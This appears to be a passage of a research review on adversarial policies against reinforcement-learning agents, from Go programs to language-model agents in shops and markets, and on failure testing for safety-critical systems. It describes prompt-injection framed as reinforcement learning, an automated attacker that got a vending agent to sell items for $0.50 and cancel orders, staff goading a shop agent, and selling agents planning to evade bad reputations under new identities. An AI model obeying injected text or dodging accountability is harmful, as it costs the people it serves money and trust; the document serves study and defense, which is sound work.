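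The choice of which actions to remove clearly matters. But the attacker here controls the game itself, which an opposing player could not do. The victim keeps training under the attack and doesn't recover, as expected when its best move is no longer available. A human in the same position would lose too, so the failure is not specific to AI. It is more like an equipment fault, and Kujur mentions disabled hardware as one way actions could become unavailable.

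### The cases compared

The 2017 Dota bot is the closest parallel to the Go result, but the case is poorly documented. Each of the other cases lacks something important, often because nobody ran the decisive test.

| Case | Victim at human level? | Only legal actions? | Attacker otherwise weak? | Alien failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota bot, creep pulling | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
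| OpenAI Five, ten-game streak | Yes, with 17 heroes | Yes | No, winners were mostly very strong | Partly |
| AlphaStar and its exploiters | Yes, by the end of training | Yes | Possibly, as specialists | Unknown |
| TiZero, MADRID search | Unknown | No, the search sets up the situation | No attacker | Unknown |
| Leela Chess Zero, consistency checks | Yes | No opponent | No attacker | Unknown |
| Simulated cars, neutral attackers | Probably not | Yes, within the simulator | Unknown | Unknown, may be blocking |
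| Overcooked, rational adversary | Unknown | Yes | No, excellent with the right partner | Probably, but shared |
| Simulated teams, SUB-PLAY | No human standard | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Small poker and grid games, action removal | No | No | Does not apply | No |

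## Agents built on language models

A language-model agent has a policy in the same sense that a Go program does. The model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some of what it writes goes to software tools that search the web, send messages or make payments. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve how well it performs tasks and follows instructions.

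People and trained attackers have talked agents built on language models into absurd deals, even though the models' training text describes many swindles. KataGo's failure against ring-shaped groups of stones is less surprising, because it had hardly ever encountered them in training. The newest language models resist known attacks much better than those of a year ago, but less is known about how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying.

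### Who plays whom

The victim is the deployed agent, for example one that buys supplies for a company. The adversary is anyone else whose words reach it, such as a seller, a customer, another company's agent or the owner of a web page. The adversary's legal actions are sending messages, making offers and publishing web content.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) treats prompt injection as a single-player reinforcement-learning problem. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. The state consists of the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text written so far, and each action adds a token to that text. The reward comes at the end and depends on whether the victim did what the attacker wanted and whether it also finished the user's task, since a victim that visibly fails may arouse suspicion.

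The comparison with games is loose. A trade normally benefits both sides, so there is no zero-sum score, and a seller who earns a lot from an agent may just have good products. Conversation also has no rule book to define which moves are allowed. A workable test is whether the system lets any outsider take the action. Anyone can send a shop a message, for example, but only an intruder can edit its database. Lying passes this test even where it is fraud, just as causing a crash was a legal move in the driving simulator.

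Developers also replace their models every few months, which can spoil an attack that depends on one version. Between releases, though, the weights stay the same in every copy of a model, so an attacker faces a fixed victim. If agents kept learning from their interactions, an attacker could influence what they learned. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) demonstrated such influence, but only with one small model in games with two choices per player.

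### Training an opponent against a language model

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the robot experiments. In one of its games, two players divide coins over repeated rounds. In each round, the coins are worth more to one player than to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If the two requests add up to more than the number of coins available, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

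Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, and the players swap positions after the first round. Their totals over two rounds are:

| How they play | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaves the coins to whoever values them more | 100 | 100 |
| Both always ask for everything | 55 | 55 |
| Player 1 always asks for everything, Player 2 stays generous | 105 | 50 |

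Greed gains Player 1 only 5 points in the last row and costs Player 2 50, so the game is far from zero-sum.

Language models trained against each other with ordinary reinforcement learning all became greedy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way also learned to exploit a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was too cooperative. The larger model was using little reasoning, so this is weak evidence about how it would play at its best.

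Piche and colleagues then trained an agent with a method that discourages actions that help the opponent when the agent has been doing badly, and encourages them when it has been doing well. The resulting agent reciprocates. A new opponent that trained against a frozen copy of it didn't learn to exploit it and moved toward cooperation instead. In the table, a player gets 55 points instead of 100 when both players are greedy, which may explain this result.

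Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a seller whose policy stayed fixed. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was its share of the available savings:

$$R = \frac{B - P}{B - C}$$

*B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the agreed price. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 0.75. On 128 test products, including some for which no deal was possible, the trained buyer averaged 0.77, against 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.01 for the same model before training. In one case with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10, said $30 was its best offer and bought the product at that price.

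This buyer is probably just a good negotiator rather than an adversarial policy. An adversarial policy should depend on its particular victim, but this buyer also outperformed GPT-5.4 as a buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never faced in training. The software also intercepted any offer the seller made below its own cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to cause such mistakes, which are the blind spots a real attacker would look for.

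OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned a reward whenever a defender failed, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and for completing their original tasks. In test scenarios outside its training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in more than four fifths of cases, while human testers succeeded in about one eighth.

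OpenAI also tried the attacker on a real agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker practiced on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used, and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The Go attack also worked by practicing on a copy and then beating the original. But GPT-Red's training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. GPT-Red also succeeded against nearly every model it faced, up to GPT-5.5, so it looks more like a strong general attacker than a weak player with one trick.

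### Shops and simulated markets

In a trial with the testing company Andon Labs, Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop for its staff, who needed no training to get bargains from it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to The Decoder, it also turned down $100 for a product worth $15.

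For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper agent records of what it had paid for its stock, and added another agent as its manager. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the manager did.

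Staff kept finding new ways to trick the agent. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. The agent eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to step in. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled tests in a simulated market where agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses made false claims about awards, popularity or their rivals, and others tried prompt injection. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but often worked on GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

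Every model, however, strongly favored the first offer it received. Depending on the model and market, the models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this without lying, by answering quickly.

It isn't clear how much harm the habit of taking the first offer does. If the businesses in this test were identical, as they were in a companion test, it did none. But customers generally did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Going from three search results to a hundred reduced the benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal, Hua and colleagues suspect that haste is partly why.

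Some market failures occur without an attacker. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports sellers undercutting each other until they charged less than their goods cost. Agents can also turn hostile without being asked to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), selling agents often planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

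Real markets are too complicated for anyone to calculate exploitability, but a small game allows it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, play a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants to match the other, Column, who wants to avoid a match:

| Prizes (Row, Column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
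| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and averages 1.875. The models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies because of its possible payoff of 8. If Row plays Top 97% of the time, Column can reduce Row's average to 1.03 by always playing Right. Most of the models were still exploitable when they had access to a random number generator.

### Defenses and attackers who adapt

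A defense that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against someone who studies it, as happened with the repaired Go programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defense, get past published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that, against three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), attacks that only disguised a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

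Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks with attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The test was small, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

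The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. They built a tool that earns extra reward for finding a different technique, and retrained models on its attacks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries against the retrained models succeeded on at most a tenth of the 40 tasks. The result resembles David Wu's account of the ring attacks, in which training on some varieties gave little protection against the rest.

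Reported success rates depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on the model succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time, and with a hundred, nearly two thirds. If every attempt had the same independent 5% chance, at least one in a hundred would almost always succeed, so the model was evidently vulnerable in some situations and close to safe in others.

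An agent's vulnerability also depends on its setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded more than half the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the Sol version fails on about one in 2,000 of those sent to it directly. Attacks that arrive through tools and outside content are harder to stop. A later model, GPT-6 Sol, still fails on nearly 3% of them, according to OpenAI's October figures (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15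 attempts 2% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

However, the security company PromptArmor reports that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has a reason to publicize such results, but they are still evidence that the problem isn't solved. Fifteen attempts, or even 250, are also far fewer than the Go adversary needed.

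### Does size help?

Researchers at FAR AI, including several who worked on the Go attacks, measured how a language model's robustness changes with its size (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*). They mostly studied models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of text to make the model choose the wrong class.

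Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest model in one family almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. On a task involving comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness with fewer examples but more computation. They were also more robust when the added text appeared in a slightly different place than in training, but no model reliably resisted the attack when the text was at the beginning.

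Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep up with a defender. The relation is roughly

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training, *A* is the computation the attacker needs for a fixed success rate, and *k* and *s* depend on the model. In every model they studied, *s* was below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. But larger models were more expensive to attack at a given level of defense. If that trend continues, defense could eventually become cheaper than attack. This is an extrapolation from small models doing simple tasks, and an agent that reads web pages for hours gives an attacker many more openings.

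### What a competent clerk would have done

For agents that buy and sell, a competent shop clerk is a reasonable comparison for judging which of these failures are alien. The clerk knows far less than the model but understands the job.

| Error | Would the clerk avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Cutting an expensive item to $0.50 because an outsider wanted it | Yes |
| Announcing that an employee is now chief executive | Yes |
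| Promising one item to several buyers | Yes, if honest |
| Turning down $100 for a $15 product | Yes |
| Giving discounts to colleagues who keep asking | Not always |
| Believing invented awards and reviews | Often not |
| Taking the first offer without comparing | Usually, for a large purchase |
| Choosing Top in matching pennies | No |

In the original laboratory experiment, 96% of people also made the last error, choosing Top. Another of the shop's mistakes came from ignorance of the law. The agent and its manager were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, which a US law of 1958 forbids. Few human clerks would know about that law, though some might question why a snack shop was trading in onions.

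Believing fake reviews is ordinary gullibility, and stronger models do it less. The preference for first offers is more like KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones, because a model that was very good at resisting manipulation still favored first offers. Shop agents give no measure of confidence like KataGo's estimated probability of winning, since their cheerful messages don't reveal how sure they are.

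Prompt injection is the hardest case to classify because only some of the failures it causes look like mistakes a person might make. A clerk may well obey a convincing email from somebody posing as the boss, mistaking who sent it. But the clerk would not obey an instruction in a supplier's leaflet to buy from nobody else, because the supplier has no authority over the shop. A language model might obey either one, since it receives them as text in the same input as its user's instructions and has to learn which text to follow.

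## Does the claim hold for reinforcement-learning agents in general?

The evidence so far is very good for KataGo and much thinner for everything else. Whether it adds up to a general weakness depends on which of three claims somebody has in mind:

- The existence claim: for any agent that plays imperfectly, some policy beats it.
- The cheap-attack claim: a policy that costs little to train, and is otherwise weak, beats a particular agent.
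- The general claim: such a cheap, weak policy exists for almost every agent that plays at human level.

The claim that every imperfect agent has an opponent that can exploit it is nearly true by definition, since such an agent has an exploitability above zero. Wang and colleagues take this for granted in Go, where perfect play is out of reach and KataGo therefore "must have weak spots". But that opponent could be a perfect player, which would beat everyone else too and would take too much computation to build. The claim therefore doesn't imply that agents make blunders an amateur would avoid.

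The claim that an agent can be attacked with little compute applies to one agent at a time, and it is true of KataGo. Extending it to reinforcement-learning agents in general means extrapolating from such cases, and most of the real disagreement is about whether that is justified.

All of this assumes a zero-sum game. In the coin-collecting game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, every victim scored zero against an unrestricted adversary because the adversary collected no coins. When sabotage is that easy, the claim that an attack takes little compute is trivial. Outside zero-sum games, the claim is interesting only if the adversary has to play in a way that would make sense with some partner.

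### The argument from rare situations

The usual case for the general claim has four premises:

1. Training improves an agent's play in the situations it visits.
2. Training leaves the agent bad at some situations it rarely visits.
3. An opponent can steer play into those situations.
4. Making the agent stronger, or letting it search more, doesn't close the gap.

None of these mentions Go, so if they hold for reinforcement learning in general, the conclusion should too. The support for them is uneven.

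That training improves play where it visits is close to a description of the algorithms, since a position that comes up twice as often has twice the influence on the network. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, examined how this plays out in AlphaZero agents. The positions in their games follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency *f* of a position falls as a power of its rank *r*:

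$$f(r) \propto r^{-a}$$

With *a* = 1, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. The agents reduced their errors on the most common positions first, even though those were harder to model. Since training has to stop at some point, the rarest positions are the most likely to remain unlearned.

Most of those unfamiliar situations are harmless because networks generalize. The simulated wrestlers and the runner easily handled opponents that moved at random. The premise holds only for some rare situations, but an adversary needs to find only one of them.

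A rough calculation shows how little self-play penalizes such a flaw. Suppose vulnerable rings come up in 0.1% of games, the upper end of David Wu's estimate, and one copy of KataGo always loses those games to an otherwise identical copy without the flaw. The flawed copy then wins 49.95% of their games, a gap of about a third of an Elo point. A developer would need around four million test games to distinguish this gap from chance. An adversary that produces a ring in nearly every game can exploit the same flaw to win 97% of the time.

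Blind spots also have sources other than rarity. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports on AlphaZero-style agents that learned Nim. Players take turns removing counters from heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a short rule. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against a perfect opponent. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are an example. Removing a single counter from any of them gives the next player a winning position. Knowing all but one of the digits in a column gives no hint whether the number of ones is even, so a network that learns by gradual approximation has little to guide it toward the rule.

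The agents had more trouble as the board grew, and in some positions they overlooked the best move, which a child who knows the rule would find. This shows that agents trained by self-play can fail to learn a simple concept that matters in practically every game. But these agents aren't an example of strong players with a hidden flaw, because they weren't at human level on the larger boards.

The evidence that an opponent can steer play is strongest in Go, and it includes attacks that don't use rings of stones. In an early version of their work, Timbers and colleagues describe an adversary that kept playing until the board was almost full. Their AlphaZero agent then passed, predicting a certain win, and lost when the computer rules counted the dead stones. They suspect that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten how these games end.

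Steering is probably harder in many other games. The adversary usually has to give up a lot on the way. In Go, a player who is far behind can continue for a hundred moves and win everything back with one capture, but a chess player that far behind normally gets checkmated first. In Stratego, good play involves a great deal of randomness. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, draws both its starting arrangement and its moves at random from its policy, so an adversary can't rely on getting the same reply twice.

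The premise about strength and search is the weakest of the four. KataGo supports it, since it still lost most of its games when searching with ten million visits per move. Neumann and Gros add evidence that increasing network size can even hurt performance. In games where late positions are unusually common, larger networks seemed to fit those positions at the expense of some accuracy on early positions, which matter more.

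Evidence from the board game Diplomacy points the other way. Seven players compete for control of Europe, so a player no better than the others should average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an attempt to exploit bots in a version without negotiation. The researchers invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. The humans played 35 games against each kind of bot, starting with the weakest, and each game had one human against six copies of the same bot.

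| Bot | Humans' average score |
|---|---|
| An older bot | 39.1% |
| A better bot, trained on human games | 22.5% |
| The better bot with search added | 5.7% |

Search lowered the humans' score from well above break-even to well below it. Two people with 35 games are a much weaker test than a trained adversary, but the same people attacked all three bots, so the comparison between the bots is still useful. Search also helped a lot against the gift attack in Go. A safer premise is that strength and search don't *reliably* protect agents from such attacks. With that premise, the argument gives a reason to suspect that any new agent is vulnerable, but it can't show that almost every agent has a weakness that attackers can exploit with few resources.

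### The argument from Go's favorable conditions

Another argument is that if programs fail even in Go, agents in more open-ended settings will probably do worse. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Go programs should be easy to defend because Go is a narrow, zero-sum game that they play far better than people. In such a game, robustness needn't make a program weaker, because a perfect player wins from any winning position, whoever the opponent is. A spam filter, by contrast, may depend on clues that work well on ordinary email but are easy to fake.

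Wang and colleagues reasoned similarly when they chose KataGo, expecting a successful attack to suggest that "a broad swathe of other systems" is vulnerable. But they also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, which would weaken that inference.

The concession matters because the argument covers only the defender's advantages. Attackers in Go can download the victim, simulate the game exactly and practice a million times at no risk, and a single late capture can make up for all their earlier losses. Someone attacking a warehouse robot might have none of these advantages, but would also have many more kinds of action to try.

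The gap between programs and people may also be a little smaller than the argument suggests. Shin Jin-seo needed only two handicap stones to win this year's match, though he also had five hours for the deciding game, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report. The gap is still large, and KataGo was vulnerable to the ring attack despite it.

The failure in Go is a good reason to expect that strong agents elsewhere have serious blind spots. There is less evidence that an attacker could find them easily, because the difficulty depends on access to the agent and the ability to simulate its environment, both of which were close to ideal in Go.

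### Is self-play to blame?

Nearly all the strong agents with well-documented adversarial policies learned by self-play, so self-play may cause the vulnerability, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect this, partly because a program is under little pressure to explore when its only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning.

If this is right, the general claim would no longer cover agents that learn in other ways, such as a driving agent trained among recorded human drivers. It would still cover most of the agents that have beaten humans at board games and video games. The claim that KataGo can be attacked with little compute is true whatever caused the weakness.

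The Diplomacy result fits this objection, because that bot learned from human games and then added search. But the argument from rare situations doesn't depend on self-play. Every training method draws its experience from some range of situations, and an opponent can look for situations outside that range. Self-play may just make the range narrower than it needs to be. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem is deep learning in general.

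The details of self-play may also matter more than whether an agent was trained with it. Straka and colleagues note that the developers of an earlier agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, found that rewarding only wins in self-play produced an overly aggressive strategy that was easy to exploit. Their own agent also learned from wins and losses alone, but with far more training, and became the best player in the game. It plays using a running average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. They expect this to preserve good replies to opponents that no longer appear in self-play. The averaged network was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one over most of the training, but they didn't measure exploitability.

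### Failed attacks that nobody reports

Failed attempts to beat a superhuman program often go unpublished, so the published record could consist of a few vulnerable agents picked out from many robust ones. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, which seriously weakens the claim that reinforcement-learning agents in general are vulnerable. The claim that KataGo can be beaten with few resources is unaffected, because many people outside the team have reproduced the ring attack.

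At least one failed attack has been published. Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess version of AlphaZero at several stages of its training. The attack beat the agent trained for 50,000 steps but not the versions trained for 100,000 or more, and further runs gave similar results. The agent did not play at champion level. With search, it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, and without search it couldn't beat level 0.

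Timbers and colleagues suspect that their adversary never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The attack on KataGo avoided this problem by starting against early, weak networks. Timbers and colleagues also used standard settings without tuning them, because each experiment was so expensive. The failure of their attack is therefore only weak evidence that chess programs are safe.

A failed attack can also make an agent look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues nearly cancelled the run that produced the ring attack, and if they had, KataGo would now look robust. Some of the unreported failures may be attacks that researchers stopped too early.

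Even without this bias, there would be too few cases to support the general claim. If researchers attacked five unrelated agents chosen at random and beat all five, the true share of vulnerable agents could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that more than 90% are vulnerable would take 29 successes in a row. There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all descend from the same design.

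### What the attacker was allowed

The ring attack needed unrestricted access to KataGo's network and about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It is debatable whether these requirements are modest. If they aren't, the claim that attacks need few resources is weaker, and so is the claim about reinforcement-learning agents in general. The claim that such attacks exist doesn't depend on the resources they need.

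Other attacks needed much less computation. The pass attack took about a thousandth of KataGo's computation, and Gleave and colleagues needed less than 3% of their victims' training steps. Timbers and colleagues ran their early experiments for a day on 68 of Google's AI chips. More importantly, an attack has to be discovered only once, and people now use the ring attack with no computation and no access to the network.

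Some search methods may also need less computation. Samvelyan stresses that MADRID, which searches for bad positions in simulated football, needs no training, though an attacker would still have to reach those positions in play.

The objection is stronger for agents that someone has tried to defend. Wang and colleagues spent another 1,155 GPU-days adapting their adversary to a KataGo network that had trained on ring positions, but the adversary won only 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. They think much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo take too much compute to exploit. The weakness was hard to find without computers even in the undefended program. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before them.

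KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats, whereas a person who lost to the same trick a hundred times would adapt. This objection limits all three claims to frozen agents, but it doesn't refute any of them, because they are about fixed policies. Most deployed agents are frozen, at least between updates, so the limit excludes only a minority of them.

A frozen agent can also be hard for people to beat. Straka and colleagues kept one unchanged version of their Generals.io agent on a public ranking for two months, and anyone could view recordings of all its games. It came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It won about 70% of its games against the highest-rated humans.

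### Small games

The attack on simulated robots did poorly with four-legged bodies, where the adversary controlled fewer of the victim's inputs. The general claim has to leave out games small enough for an agent to play perfectly. A program that never makes a mistake at tic-tac-toe can't be exploited, so even the claim that an adversarial policy exists doesn't apply to it.

That barely weakens the claim, because the agents people worry about work in large, complicated settings. The limited evidence suggests that attacks work better as the setting gets larger. The Nim agents got worse as the board grew. In the poker games that Kujur studied, the trained attacker's advantage over random removal of actions grew from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531. That attacker wasn't playing legally, though, so this is only indirect support.

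### What would count against the general claim

The most telling evidence would be a strong agent that survives well-funded attacks by people who didn't build it. Old adversaries wouldn't do for such a test, and neither would a match against a human champion. The attackers would need to:

- train new adversaries against the frozen agent, with the access that the Go researchers had;
- spend at least as large a share of the victim's training computation as the ring attack did, and preferably several times more;
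- start from several different points, including weak early versions of the victim, so that the adversary has something to learn from;
- commit in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is.

Attackers would also have to keep going after progress seemed to stop, as the team attacking KataGo did. One agent that withstood such an attack would show that robustness is possible, and several, in different kinds of games, would refute the claim that almost every agent has a weakness that can be found with little compute.

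Other results would weaken the claim more gradually. Adversaries might keep winning but turn out to be good players in general, which would mean the victims were just not strong enough yet. Training on a few attacks might start to protect agents against quite different ones. Or a successful attack might come to require as much compute as training a strong agent from scratch.

Ataraxos, a recent Stratego agent, would make a good test case. It has beaten the best Stratego player in the world, and it won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Its main training run took a week on 16 processors. Ataraxos takes over a second to search before each move, which would make an attack slow, but attackers could start with its network alone, without search, as KataGo's attackers did.

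Attacking the Generals.io agent would take even less computation. The agent trained for seven days on four processors, and Straka and colleagues have published their training code and a simulator that runs over 40 million game turns a second on a single processor. An attack that used the same share of its victim's training computation as the ring attack did would take about one day on those four processors, so a university group could use a hundred times that much computation before giving up.

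## Why such failures matter more in safety-critical systems

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, the only damage is a lost game. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or destroy a great deal of property. Automated trading is safety-critical in a looser sense, because a faulty program can lose huge sums of money in minutes.

Wang and colleagues name trading and self-driving cars as places where failures like KataGo's "could have dire consequences". Their concern doesn't require these systems to be easier to exploit than Go programs. It rests on four claims:

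- One failure can cost more than a great many successes earn.
- An opponent chooses the occasion, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common in use.
- Developers validate a system, freeze it and install many copies, so an exploit that works once will probably work again, and on every copy.
- Attackers may be able to develop the exploit on a similar system that anyone can download.

### What a clean test record proves

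Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of ordinary trials. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below about 0.01% takes ten times as many trials, again with no failures.

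This soon becomes impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that considers one accident caused by its car to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the formula above, the company would have to test the car for 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% sure of that.

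The bound also applies only to trials like the ones in the test. Suppose a weakness shows up in one ordinary trial in 10,000. A test of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of missing it, and the developer might reasonably accept the risk. But someone who knows how to trigger the weakness can do so on the first try. Against KataGo, for example, the adversary won 97% of the time, even though vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games.

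Testers can find failures much more efficiently by targeting risky starting conditions than by running random trials. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely an agent is to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely for the network to learn from, so it learned mostly from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The researchers then drew many random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

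| Simulated agent | Random trials needed to find a failure | Trials needed with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car that must not hit a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Two-legged robot that must not fall | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures are medians over five agents. The robot had trained for 300,000 episodes, so finding one failure at random took more than a third as many episodes as its training.

The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. The tester runs risky situations more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for the difference in frequency. If a situation is ten times as common in the test as in reality, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure.

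Uesato and colleagues' method depends on early versions of an agent failing in the same ways as the finished one, which isn't always true. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that beat KataGo's newest network also worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Uesato and colleagues varied only the shape of the track and the robot's starting posture, and their agents faced no opponent who could respond to their actions.

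### What one weakness can cost

The expected yearly loss from failures is

$$L = N\,\big[(1-a)\,p_0 + a\,p_1\big]\,C$$

where *N* is the number of jobs the system does, *a* the share of jobs in which it meets an attacker, *p*₀ its failure rate in ordinary jobs, *p*₁ its failure rate against an attacker, and *C* the cost of a failure.

In an invented example, a system does a million jobs a year and earns $10 on each. It fails in one ordinary job in a million, and each failure costs $1 million. Without attackers, it earns $10 million a year and loses about $1 million to failures, leaving a profit of about $9 million. If one job in 10,000 involves an attacker who succeeds half the time, the 100 attacks cause 50 more failures and the expected loss rises to $51 million, even though the system still succeeds in more than 99.99% of its jobs. Eighteen such attacks a year would wipe out the original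 profit.

If each failure cost $10, as it might in a game, a weakness that caused about 50 failures a year would cost about $500 annually, and nobody would need to fix it.

When many cars run the same policy, they share its weaknesses and can all fail together. If each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of falling for a trick, about ten will fall for it. If 1,000 cars run the same policy, and there is a 1% chance that the policy is vulnerable to the trick, the expected number is also ten, but either all of the cars fall for it or none do. An attacker who could test 100 unrelated tricks of this kind would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works on the whole fleet.

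*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows on a small scale how robots that share a network can fail together. Four simulated robots using the same network had to cross a grid without blocking each other. Small changes to their observations cut their success rate from 95.8% to 2.5%, because they all made the same sort of mistake and blocked each other. Special training raised the rate under attack to 77.5% with almost no loss in normal conditions. The attacker edited the robots' inputs directly, so this isn't an adversarial policy, but sharing a network would have a similar effect if the robots faced one.

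Evidence is mixed on whether these attacks transfer to other systems. In Go, the trained adversary rarely beat programs it hadn't trained against, but a person who understood the attack beat them regularly. Keeping a model private therefore protects a company better against an adversary trained on other models than against a person who understands the attack.

### Four sectors

| Sector | Likely opponents | What they can do | Learned agents in use in 2026? |
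|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Vandals, pranksters, aggressive drivers | Block the car, cut in, behave oddly near it | Yes, though reinforcement learning may be only part of the system |
| Trading | Other traders | Place and cancel orders | Very probably, but firms rarely disclose how their programs work |
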